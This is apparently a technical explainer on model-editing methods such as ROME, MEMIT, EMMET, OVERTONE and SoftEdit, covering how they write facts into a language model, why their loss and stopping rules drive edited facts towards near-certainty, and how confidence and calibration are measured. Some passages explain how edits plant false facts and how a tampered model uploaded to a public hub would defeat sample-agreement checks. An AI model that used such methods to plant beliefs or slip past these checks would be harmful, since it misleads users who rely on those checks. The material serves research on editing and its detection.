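# Confidence and sampling consistency of facts changed by model editing

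## What do ROME and MEMIT change, and how is confidence in the new fact measured?

Model editing changes something a trained language model has learned, usually a single fact, by rewriting a small part of its weights instead of training it again. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and its weights are the billions of numbers set during training. After a good edit, the model gives a new answer to one question and otherwise behaves as before. Developers want to use editing to correct errors and update old models. Researchers also deliberately insert false facts because they make a harder test. The unedited model usually gives a false fact a low probability, so a high probability afterwards must come from the edit.

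An edited model may favour its new answer strongly or only weakly. It might give that answer a probability of 99% or 30%, and might return it every time the question is repeated or only half the time. Most published scores for editing methods measure whether the answer changed, not how confident the model is in the new answer.

### The fact and the edit

Model-editing research represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). A prompt supplies the subject and relation. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), a paper on detecting edits, gives the example "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which a model that has learned the fact will complete with "Paris". An edit replaces the object, here with Rome, and keeps the subject and relation. Rome is the *edit target*, the sentence used to make the change is the *edit prompt*, and any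 rewording of that sentence is a *paraphrase prompt*.

*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and used it to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The paper then tested the edited model on prompts that look nothing like the edit prompt. Given a prompt about traveling from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, the model wrote about taking a train to Rome. Asked to complete a sentence about what stands across from the tower, it wrote "the Vatican".

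ROME changes one fact by altering one weight matrix in one layer. Each layer of the model has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each word. To find the place to edit, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's name inside the network, then restored internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Apart from states just before the output, the ones that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name, and much of their effect came from the feed-forward blocks there. ROME treats such a block as a lookup table that takes a subject and returns its properties, and it rewrites the entry for one subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the edit goes into layer 18 and takes about two seconds.

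*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds on ROME to introduce MEMIT, which writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). In one demonstration, MEMIT wrote the results of the November 2022 United States elections into GPT-J, an edit closer to what a developer would want than changing which country a tower is in. ROME and MEMIT are both *locate-then-edit methods*, which pick the layers thought to store a fact and compute the new weights by a formula. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (November 2026) still tests both, along with a successor, AlphaEdit, on the same two datasets as the early papers.

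### CounterFact and zsRE

Meng and colleagues assembled the CounterFact dataset for ROME. It has 21,919 records, each of which specifies a false fact to edit into the model. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit prompt is "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", and a paraphrase prompt is "Gazi University is headquartered in". The record also lists *neighbourhood prompts* about other institutions that really are in Ankara, such as Agricultural Bank, and the edit should not change the model's answers to these. Some paraphrase prompts open with an unrelated sentence, such as a remark about the Indomalayan realm before a question about an American football player, so the paraphrase test covers irrelevant context as well as new wording.

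zsRE is older, and nobody built it for editing. Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, wanted to extract facts from text, and they did it by turning each relation into ordinary questions. Editing researchers took over the questions. A typical record asks in what year the Panzer 58 was commissioned, with 1958 as the edit target, a reworded question as the paraphrase, and an unrelated question to check for damage. All the edit targets in zsRE are true. A model that becomes very sure of a zsRE edit has become sure of something correct, so results on CounterFact bear more directly on confident falsehoods.

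Papers on both datasets report three main scores, though the names vary slightly. *Edit success* (or efficacy) is the share of edits that work on the edit prompt. *Paraphrase success* (or generalisation) is the share that work on paraphrase prompts. *Locality* (or specificity) is the share of prompts about other facts on which the edited model still favours the right answer. For example, it should still place the Louvre in Paris.

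The datasets define a successful edit differently. On CounterFact, an edit succeeds if the new object has a higher probability than the old one. Suppose that after an edit the model gives Rome (the new object) 4% and Paris (the old one) 3%, with the other 93% spread over different continuations. That edit is a full success and scores the same as one that raises Rome to 99%.

The edit-success test is loose enough that unedited models pass it on some records. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues measured an edit success of 22.2% for GPT-2 XL before any editing, because the model already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in about a fifth of the records. For the newer Llama 3 (8B), Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, report 7.85% before editing. These figures should not be read as the models' confidence in the falsehoods, and neither should a figure of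 100% after editing.

The ROME paper also reports a more informative number, the average gap between the two probabilities. MEND, an editing method that trains a second network to compute the weight changes, had an edit success rate of 99.1% on GPT-2 XL, with an average gap of 70.9 percentage points. On paraphrase prompts, ROME had a success rate of 96.4% and an average gap of 62.7 points. A gap of that size still means that Rome is usually much more probable than Paris, but it is far from the near-certainty a reader might infer from "96.4%". Because the gap is an average, it may combine prompts where the edit worked fully with others where it had little effect.

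zsRE has a stricter rule: the edit target must be the model's single most probable answer. *Has this Fact been Edited?* applies that rule to paraphrase prompts from CounterFact too, and there only 722 of 1,000 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL pass. The samples of records differ, so the comparison with 96.4% is rough, but most of the drop probably comes from the rule.

A model's top answer can still have a low probability. When Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts that unedited GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the correct object had an average probability of 27%. Much of the remaining probability presumably goes to other reasonable continuations of the sentence. The 27% is still a useful baseline for judging edited facts, because it is roughly the probability that GPT-2 XL gives to a fact it already knows at that point in the text.

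Longer answers complicate measurement further because many evaluations use *teacher forcing*, in which the evaluator feeds the correct answer into the model and checks, at each position, whether the model would have predicted the next piece. If the edit target is "Horacio Coppola", the model gets credit for predicting "Coppola" after being given "Horacio", even if it would never have produced "Horacio" itself. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the procedure as a single pass over the question and answer together, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions.

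*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared this style of testing with free generation, in which the model continues from its own words and another language model judges the result. On QAEdit, the paper's benchmark of real questions, ROME's success on Llama 3 fell from 98.7% to 69.1% and MEMIT's from 96.7% to 64.9%. The paper's headline result, a fall from about 96% to 38.5%, understates how well locate-then-edit methods held up, because it averages over six methods, including GRACE, which scored about 1%. Some later work, such as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), treats free generation as a core measure.

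### From probabilities to sampled text

A language model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. If it instead draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers can differ between runs. Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, so their results show which answer the model gives but not how often it would give that answer under random sampling.

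*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves them alone. Lower values favour the leading token, until near zero the procedure becomes greedy decoding, and higher values even things out. Take an invented case in which an edited model gives Rome 60%, Paris 30% and Lyon 10%:

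| Temperature | Rome | Paris | Lyon | Chance that two samples match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 37% |

The weights are identical in all three rows. Any claim that an edited model repeats its answer therefore needs to include the sampling temperature, because a low enough temperature will make almost any model look consistent.

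### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

*Target probability* is the probability the edited model assigns to the edit target after a specified prompt. In the table, it is 60% at temperature 1.

*Next-token entropy* measures how spread out the probabilities are over the next token, regardless of which token is most likely. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as more tokens share it. Entropy can therefore be low even when an edit has failed. If the model still gives the original answer, Paris, a probability of 99%, both the entropy and the target probability are close to zero.

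*Sample agreement* is how often independently sampled answers to one prompt mean the same thing. It can be high even when target probability is low and next-token entropy is high. Suppose that after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" the model gives 40% to "Rome", 30% to "the" and 30% to "central", and that the last two always continue as "the city of Rome" and "central Rome". Target probability is only 40% and next-token entropy is considerable, yet every sample puts the tower in Rome. Target probability and sample agreement are closest when the answer is a single token and the prompt leaves no other way to begin the response. In that case, samples can also be used to estimate target probability, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* points out that enough samples from a closed model could, in theory, approximate its hidden probabilities.

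*Agreement across rewordings* compares answers to different prompts that ask for the same fact. A model can give the same answer every time it sees one prompt and still contradict itself on another, so sampling a single wording repeatedly won't reveal the inconsistency. *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that probes ROME edits by hand, found that the edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome or Paris depending on the prompt. The model answered Rome only when the prompt included the words "Eiffel Tower".

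Many editing papers report a "consistency" score and a "generation entropy". These names can be confusing, because neither score compares the model's samples with each other. The consistency score compares the model's free text about the subject with Wikipedia articles on things that share the new property, so it checks whether text about the Eiffel Tower has started to resemble text about Rome. Generation entropy falls when the model repeats itself within a passage, so it catches output like "medicine medicine medicine". CounterFact lists some of its prompts several times to give the model more than one chance to produce a relevant continuation, and these continuations could be used to measure sample agreement.

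### Calibration, and why agreement matters

Confidence is measured for a single answer. *Calibration* is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right, so measuring it takes many answers. A model is well calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, and likewise at other levels. A model can be very confident without being well calibrated, and good calibration is possible even when the model is unsure of nearly everything.

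When an edit inserts a false fact, a "correct" answer can mean one that matches the edit target or one that is true. If a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome gives "Rome" a probability of 98%, the answer is a confident success by the first standard and a confident error by the second. The same model can be well calibrated by one standard and very overconfident by the other, so a calibration result for CounterFact edits means little unless the reader knows which standard the evaluator used. The two standards coincide on zsRE, where the edit targets are true.

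People who cannot look up an answer often ask a model several times and trust the answer that keeps coming back. Some automated monitors use the same idea, including semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, two checks for made-up answers that flag disagreement among repeated samples from one model. This is a reasonable way to catch errors that the model invents afresh on each run, but an edit puts one particular wrong answer into the weights that every sample draws on. The person asking may not know about the edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* notes that anyone can upload a modified model to a public hub without validation or testing. If that model answered "Rome" ten times out of ten, a user who relies on agreement would see no reason to check further.

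## Why does the editing procedure drive up the probability of the new answer?

ROME and MEMIT both work in two stages. First, a search finds a vector (a list of numbers) that makes the model give the edit target when the vector replaces a middle layer's normal output. A formula then changes the weights so that the model computes that vector, or something close to it, by itself. The search produces the high probabilities because it keeps adjusting the vector until the edit target is nearly certain. The formula determines how much of that near-certainty the edited model keeps.

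### The key vector

In the ROME paper, Meng and colleagues describe the lookup table in a feed-forward block as a store of keys and values. The block has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the model's current state into a vector, the *key*. The second, W, multiplies the key to give another vector, the *value*, which the block adds back to the state. If the key for "Eiffel Tower" is k, the block returns Wk, and later layers turn that into "Paris". To change the answer, ROME needs k and a new value that later layers turn into "Rome".

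The key varies with the words that come before the subject, so ROME averages it over several random openings:

kₑ = (1/N) Σⱼ k(xⱼ + s)

Here s is the subject, xⱼ is one of N openings, and k(xⱼ + s) is the key at the last token of the subject's name. The paper describes 50 openings of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates, but ROME's default settings for GPT-J use 20. Words after the subject don't affect the key, because the model processes text from left to right.

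### The search for a value

The weights stay fixed during the search. The model reads the edit prompt, once for each opening, and ROME overwrites the block's output at the end of the subject's name with a trial vector z. ROME then checks how probable the edit target is at the end of the prompt and adjusts z by gradient descent, a method that takes repeated small steps in whichever direction lowers a *loss*. In the paper, the loss is

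L(z) = (1/N) Σⱼ −log P_z(o | xⱼ + p) + KL( P_z(· | p′) ‖ P(· | p′) )

where o is the edit target, p is the edit prompt, P is the original model and P_z is the model with z in place.

The first term is the negative log probability of the edit target. It is 4.6 when the target has a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50%, 0.05 at 95%, and zero only at 100%.

The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. ROME computes it on a different prompt, p′, of the form "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as a tower. The term therefore puts no direct limit on how probable "Rome" becomes on the edit prompt. It may have little effect in general. When Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed it from ROME in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, edit success on zsRE fell from 96.22%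 to 96.20%, and locality from 98.39% to 98.28%.

ROME's released code adds a third term, *weight decay*, which penalises large changes to the block's output. With the default weights for GPT-J, the total is

loss = (negative log probability) + 0.0625 × KL + 0.5 × ‖d‖ / ‖v₀‖²

where v₀ is the block's original output and d is the change that the search has made to it. The code also caps the length of d, by default at four times the length of v₀.

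### The 0.05 stopping rule

On GPT-J, the search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss drops below 0.05. Gu and colleagues describe 0.05 as ROME's standard threshold, and the released code applies it to the sum of all three loss terms.

None of the three terms can be negative. If their sum is below 0.05, the negative log probability must be below 0.05 too, and so the average probability per token is at least

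e^(−0.05) ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. A threshold of 0.7 would have let the search stop at about 50%, so the near-certainty is a direct result of the number in the code.

The two penalty terms are meant to keep the edit small, but they also count toward the 0.05 threshold. A search that reaches the threshold therefore has to make the edit target slightly more probable than it would without them. If the penalties add up to 0.02, for example, the negative log probability has to fall below 0.03, which requires a probability of about 97%.

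The 95% is an average over the tokens of the edit target and over all the prompts in the search, which leaves some room for lower numbers:

- An edit target of three tokens, each at 95.1%, has a probability of only about 86% as a whole.
- With 20 prompts, one of them could be as low as 37% if the other 19 were at 100%.

The guarantee also doesn't hold if the search runs out of steps before reaching the threshold, which can happen when the loss includes a term that conflicts with the edit. Gu and colleagues added a penalty to protect what the model knew about five unrelated entities. With a penalty weight above 0.05, ROME failed to reach the threshold even in 1,000 steps.

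If the stopping rule makes edited facts so probable, stopping earlier should make them less probable. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) tested this by ending the search as soon as the edit target was the most probable token on every prompt used in the search. With EMMET, a version of ROME that edits many facts at once, the average probability of an edited fact in Llama 3 (8B) fell from 99% to 61%. The unedited model gave 49% to facts it had already learned. After 10,000 edits, edit success was 93% with the early stop and 85% without it, and the early stop cut the time per edit to about a quarter. Most of the extra probability was apparently unnecessary for changing the answer.

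### Writing the vector into the weights

At the end of the search, the model's weights are still the original ones. The 95% applies to a model with a vector held in place by hand, and ROME still has to make the block produce that vector, vₑ, when it receives the key kₑ. Many changes to W would do this. ROME picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least, which has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, with Λ = (vₑ − Wkₑ) / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

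Ŵ is the new matrix. C is a summary of the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, and using it keeps the change away from directions that many other keys share. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column times one row. Multiplying kₑ by Ŵ cancels the denominator and gives exactly vₑ.

For any other key k′, the same algebra gives

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + α (vₑ − Wkₑ), with α = (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₑ)

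α measures how strongly the edit affects a prompt. It is 1 for the key in the formula and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. For a paraphrase, it can be anywhere in between. In the CounterFact record on Gazi University, the edit prompt has "The headquarters of" before the university's name, while the paraphrase begins with the name, so the two produce different keys. Even if α were 1 for the paraphrase, the words after the name would still differ. The search never measured the probability of the edit target after those words, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to paraphrases.

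Under the published formula, it isn't guaranteed for the edit prompt either. The key kₑ is an average over many openings, and a real prompt produces a key that is only near the average. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code does something slightly different. In two places it replaces the average with kₒ, the key from the edit prompt without any opening:

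Ŵ = W + (vₑ − Wkₒ) (C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀkₒ)

Now kₒ is the key that returns exactly vₑ. The search also includes the plain edit prompt, so the edit target's probability on that prompt should be about the same in the finished model as it reached in the search. The slip in the code makes ROME look particularly confident on the one prompt that every benchmark tests.

Gupta and colleagues compared the released code with two consistent versions on 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. The figures are the average gap between the probabilities of the new and old answers, in percentage points:

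| Key in the formula | Edit prompt | Paraphrase prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (released code) | 99.7 | 71.6 |
| Average key throughout | 97.8 | 70.9 |
| Plain key throughout | 99.4 | 63.0 |

Averaging over openings improves results on paraphrases and slightly worsens them on the edit prompt, as expected from the algebra. However, the gap is still much smaller on paraphrases than on the edit prompt in every row.

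A more serious problem with mixing the keys is that when kₒ and kₑ are very different, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights enormous. Gupta and colleagues traced a known failure of ROME, in which a single edit ruins the whole model, to this mismatch.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) tested the same facts with a version of ROME that used the average key throughout. The model no longer collapsed, but the edits often failed because the plain prompt's key was too far from the average to retrieve the new value. When the test prompt included one of the random openings from the edit, success rose to 100% on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91% on Llama 2 (7B). The edit had stored the new value in the weights, but whether the model produced it depended on the prompt's key.

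### How MEMIT can fall short of its own target

MEMIT begins with much the same search. For each fact i, Meng and colleagues look for a change dᵢ to the model's hidden state hᵢ (its running state at the end of the subject's name) at the last of the layers they plan to edit:

zᵢ = hᵢ + dᵢ, where dᵢ minimises (1/P) Σⱼ −log P(oᵢ | xⱼ + pᵢ)

Here P outside the sum is the number of prompts. In practice the loss also has penalty terms. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) lists a KL weight of 0.0625 and a weight decay of 0.5 for MEMIT on GPT-J, the same as ROME's, and up to 25 steps. MEMIT also limits the length of dᵢ to three-quarters of the length of the original hidden state on GPT-J. If the search reaches this limit, it may end before the edit target is close to certain.

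The bigger difference from ROME comes when MEMIT writes to the weights. ROME requires the new key to return the new value exactly. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, MEMIT relaxes this requirement and minimises squared errors instead, on old and new facts together:

minimise Σ_old ‖Ŵk − m‖² + Σ_new ‖Ŵk − m‖²

where m is the value that each key should return. The solution is

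Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here Δ is the change to the weights, K₁ holds the new keys, and R holds the errors that the old weights make on the new facts. C₀ represents everything the layer already stores, and is an average over ordinary text multiplied by a constant λ, typically 15,000. The formula doesn't guarantee that any one fact will be exactly right. If two subjects have similar keys but different edit targets, the result is a compromise between the targets. Fitting all the new facts must also be balanced against preserving the old ones.

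MEMIT falls short even when it edits only one fact. With a single key k and error r, the formula reduces to

Δk = r × q / (1 + q), with q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k

The fraction q / (1 + q) is always below 1, so one layer never makes the whole correction. A larger λ makes q smaller and the correction weaker. When Meng and colleagues raised λ, edit success and paraphrase success fell, while locality and fluency improved.

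Using several layers makes up for some of the loss. On GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in order. At layer l it aims for

rᵢ = (zᵢ − hᵢ) / (8 − l + 1)

where hᵢ is the hidden state at layer 8 after the edits so far. Layer 3 aims for a sixth of the total change, layer 4 for a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 for everything still missing. Since MEMIT recomputes hᵢ after each layer, later layers can correct for the shortfall of earlier ones, but no layer corrects for the last. Suppose that each layer achieves half of its aim and that its change passes up to layer 8 intact. The hidden state would then move about 77% of the way to zᵢ. That doesn't mean that the edit target would have a probability of 77%. The search measured the probability only for the full change, and what 77% of the change would do depends on the model.

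The published results fit this account. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when GPT-J was edited one fact at a time, ROME had 100% edit success until the model broke down, while MEMIT had less than 100%. In the early-stopping experiment, edited facts in Llama 3 had an average probability of 77% under ordinary MEMIT and 99% under EMMET. EMMET keeps ROME's exact requirement, which probably explains much of the difference, although the two methods may also differ in other settings.

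### A target that is always certainty

The search pushes towards 100% because of the kind of target it has. Training compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a target distribution. In ROME and MEMIT the target is *one-hot*, meaning that it gives a probability of 1 to one token and 0 to all the others. The loss against such a target is −log π(o), where π(o) is the model's probability for the edit target o. Its slope with respect to the score that the network gives o, before the software converts scores into probabilities, is

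π(o) − 1

The gradient of the loss with respect to the new answer's score is negative whenever that answer's probability is below 1, so each step of gradient descent raises the score. The increase is smaller at a probability of 60% than at 10%.

Ordinary training also uses one-hot targets, but it doesn't make models certain of everything, because the training texts don't all agree. If seven in ten texts have "Paris" at a given point and three have "Rome", the average loss is lowest when the model gives 70% to Paris and 30% to Rome. The model's probability for an answer can therefore reflect how often the data support it. An edit uses only one statement. The random openings vary the context, but the continuation is always "Rome", so the loss is lowest when the model gives Rome 100%.

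The editing procedure also can't take evidence into account, because its input is a subject, a relation and an object, with no source or degree of belief. When Meng and colleagues put real election results into GPT-J, the target was one-hot, as it is for a false fact from CounterFact. If a model then gives an edited fact a probability of 95%, that figure mostly reflects the loss and the stopping rule, not the strength of the evidence for the fact.

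### Edits that aim for less than certainty

Some newer methods change the target. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, observe that some tokens of an answer are harder to learn than others. If an edit changes the US president to Donald Trump, the model has to learn "Donald", but it can already predict "Trump" from "Donald". The usual loss keeps raising the probability of both.

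Driving up the probability of the new answer makes the model worse at reasoning from the new fact. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) on new facts with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices. As training continued, the loss on reworded questions fell. The loss on questions that require reasoning from the new fact, such as who the first lady is after a change of president, fell at first and then rose well above its level before the edit.

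Their method, OVERTONE, gives each token a softer target:

target = w × (one-hot) + (1 − w) × (the model's own prediction, filtered)

The filter removes tokens with very low scores, and w is a setting between 0 and 1. With w = 0.3 and no filtering, if the model currently gives Rome 60%, the target for Rome is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. Early in an edit, the mixture may still favour the old answer. If the model gives Rome 1% and Paris 90%, the mixture would give Rome 31% and Paris 63%. OVERTONE then goes back to the one-hot target to avoid training the model on the wrong answer.

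The softer target alone would not keep the model from becoming certain. When Rome reaches 72%, the target moves up to 80%, and so on towards 100%. What can end the climb is the other half of the method, a separate stopping rule for each token:

loss = Σᵢ max( KL(targetᵢ ‖ predictionᵢ), ε )

Once the prediction for a token is close enough to its target, the loss for that token stays at the constant ε, and the token no longer contributes to training. For example, "Trump" can stop contributing early while "Donald" continues. With w = 1 and ε = 0, OVERTONE is the same as the usual method.

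Liu and colleagues report that OVERTONE is effective, based on tests with four editing methods, two models and five datasets. However, it is meant to preserve reasoning, and the final probability of an edited fact depends on w and ε rather than on how well supported the fact is.

Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, let the user choose the probabilities. Their method, SoftEdit, is for questions with several reasonable answers, such as a case on which doctors disagree about the diagnosis. The user supplies the answers and a probability for each. The main part of the loss is

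KL( p ‖ p̂ ) + (a term for completing each answer correctly)

where p is the user's distribution and p̂ is the model's, measured on the first token of each answer. If the user wants 70% for one answer and the model gives it 90%, training now pushes the probability down. Qiu and colleagues note that conventional editing is the special case in which one answer has a probability of 1.

SoftEdit also trains the model on prompts that state one of the answers before asking the question. For these prompts, the target puts all the probability on the stated answer, so the model learns to be confident in an answer when the prompt states it and to keep the user's distribution otherwise. On three language models and three models that also take images, SoftEdit matched the intended distributions better than existing editors that Qiu and colleagues had adapted to the same goal.

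Unlike locate-then-edit methods, SoftEdit stores a small change to the model's output layer for each edit and applies it only when a new question is similar enough to the edited one. ROME's search could in principle also target a chosen probability distribution, but someone would still have to decide what the probabilities should be.

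## How probable is the new answer after an edit?

On the edit prompt, ROME usually gives the new answer a probability above 90%, and often above 99%. On paraphrase prompts the average drops to roughly 35% to 85%, depending on the model and dataset. MEMIT gives similar results when it writes a single fact, though fewer papers have measured this case.

### What the early probability gaps imply

In the 2022 ROME paper, the probability of the new object minus that of the old one averaged −4.8 percentage points in GPT-2 XL and −7.2 in GPT-J on CounterFact before editing. After a ROME edit, the average difference on the edit prompt was 97.9 points in GPT-2 XL and 99.4 in GPT-J.

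A gap isn't a target probability, but it limits what the target probability can be. Suppose that the new object has probability a, the old one has probability b, and the gap is g = a − b. Since b can't be negative, and a and b can't add up to more than 1,

g ≤ a ≤ (1 + g) / 2

The same limits hold for averages. A gap of 62.7 points on paraphrases therefore means an average target probability between 63% and 81%.

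The MEMIT paper reports success rates on CounterFact but no probability gaps. The 2024 paper that introduced EMMET reports gaps from 1,000 facts edited one at a time. In that comparison, MEMIT and ROME each changed only one layer, and ROME used the same kind of key throughout.

| Method and model | Gap on edit prompt | Implied target probability | Gap on paraphrases | Implied target probability |
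|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL (2022) | 97.9 | 98–99% | 62.7 | 63–81% |
| ROME, GPT-J (2022) | 99.4 | over 99% | 74.1 | 74–87% |
| ROME, Llama 2 7B (2024) | 99.9 | over 99% | 68.7 | 69–84% |
| MEMIT on one layer, GPT-J (2024) | 99.8 | over 99% | 72.3 | 72–86% |
| MEMIT on one layer, Llama 2 7B (2024) | 97.4 | 97–99% | 57.8 | 58–79% |

MEMIT's formula never makes the full correction, but with a single fact in GPT-J the shortfall is too small to matter on the edit prompt. It is slightly noticeable in Llama 2, and more noticeable on paraphrases. The 77% average that Gupta and colleagues found for MEMIT in Llama 3 came from an experiment with up to 10,000 edits, so it isn't a good estimate for a single edit.

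Ordinary fine-tuning can also produce near-certainty on the edit prompt, as locate-then-edit methods do. In the ROME paper, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL on the new statement produced a gap of 98.8 points, slightly more than ROME did, but the gap on paraphrases was only 46.6 points. Fine-tuning did better on paraphrases in GPT-J (71.0 points), but it also changed the answers for other subjects, making the new object 50.7 points more probable than the correct one on neighbourhood prompts. A high probability on the edit prompt is therefore easy to get, and ROME's advantage was a fairly high probability on paraphrases without this effect on other subjects.

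All of these models are small and old by 2026 standards, and I know of no reason to expect exactly the same numbers in larger ones.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) measures the target's probability using the first token of the model's output. Across 50 ROME experiments, the edit target's probability averaged above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts the model learned in pre-training. In one edit, the new answer, "Apple", reached 99.2% and the true answer, "Microsoft", fell below 0.1%.

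The higher probability did not make the edited facts more durable. When the experimenters fine-tuned the edited model on other text, the probability of the edited token dropped quickly, and the model kept its pre-trained facts better than the edited ones. A probability of 99% describes the model's next token in its current state, so it doesn't measure how much further training it would take to change the answer.

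### Paraphrases on which the edit worked

*Has this Fact been Edited?* compares next-token probabilities for edited and unedited facts in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, using only paraphrase prompts. It covers ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, a relative of MEND that writes many facts at once. Of the 1,000 edits made with each method, it includes only those for which the edit target was the model's top answer to the paraphrase.

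Before editing, the two sets of facts had almost identical probability distributions, with one peak near zero and another around 0.3. For edited facts, editing shifted the upper peak toward higher probabilities and flattened the lower one. ROME and MEND produced the largest increases, while MEMIT and MALMEN produced smaller ones. MEND also raised the probabilities of unedited facts.

The direction of this result is believable, partly because a classifier trained on the probabilities could pick out edited facts. But the paper describes the plotted quantity as the mean of the ten highest next-token probabilities, which can't exceed 0.1 because ten probabilities from one distribution add up to at most 1. A peak at 0.3 is therefore impossible under that definition. The plot presumably shows some other quantity, so it isn't a reliable source for the target's probability.

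MEMIT's smaller rise could come from the size of the batch as much as from the method, because ROME made its edits one at a time, each on a fresh copy of the model, while MEMIT wrote all 1,000 together. The filter also affects the comparison. On CounterFact in GPT-J, it kept 837 of the ROME edits and 622 of the MEMIT edits, so the plots leave out the more than a third of MEMIT's attempts where the new answer was least probable.

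### How a confident model can count as underconfident

Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), each in a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions. They edited all ten with ROME, MEND and IKE, but did not test MEMIT. IKE leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt.

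The facts came from zsRE and from a set of counterfactual edits based on Wikidata. One edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The edit prompt is "The name of the country of citizenship of Leonardo DiCaprio is", and the paraphrase is "Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship is known as". The answer counted as correct is "Syria" for the edited model and "United States of America" for the unedited model. When an answer has several tokens, the model's confidence is the product of their probabilities.

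Hasegawa and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Their main measures are the expected calibration error (ECE) and the miscalibration score (MCS):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

MCS = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (conf(b) − acc(b))

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc(b) and conf(b) are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. ECE measures the size of the gap between accuracy and confidence. MCS also keeps the sign of the gap, so a negative score means the model is underconfident. ECE is more common. For example, *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports it for 57 checkpoints of Qwen models.

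The bins make no difference to MCS. Adding up the bins' average confidences, weighted by size, gives the average over all answers, and the same goes for accuracy. The formula reduces to

MCS = mean confidence − accuracy

In a hypothetical case, an edited model gives the new answer on 98% of prompts, with a mean confidence of 90%. Its MCS is 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08, so it is underconfident by this measure even though its confidence is high on nearly all the edited facts. At 100% accuracy, any model with a mean confidence below 100% is underconfident by this measure.

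Hasegawa and colleagues report accuracy and MCS in an appendix, so adding the two recovers the mean confidence. These are the results for ROME on the Wikidata edits, in the base models:

| Model | Edit prompt: accuracy | Edit prompt: mean confidence | Paraphrase: accuracy | Paraphrase: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 93.6% | 91.8% | 52.9% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 98.6% | 94.1% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
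| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.5% | 92.3% | 67.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 98.8% | 93.3% | 67.1% | 52.8% |
| Mistral (7B) | 57.5% | 62.3% | 37.9% | 35.8% |

On the edit prompt, the invented example is close to the real results. Apart from Mistral, the models have a mean confidence of 92% to 94%, and the instruction-trained versions have 90% to 93%. "Underconfident" here means that mean confidence is high but slightly lower than accuracy.

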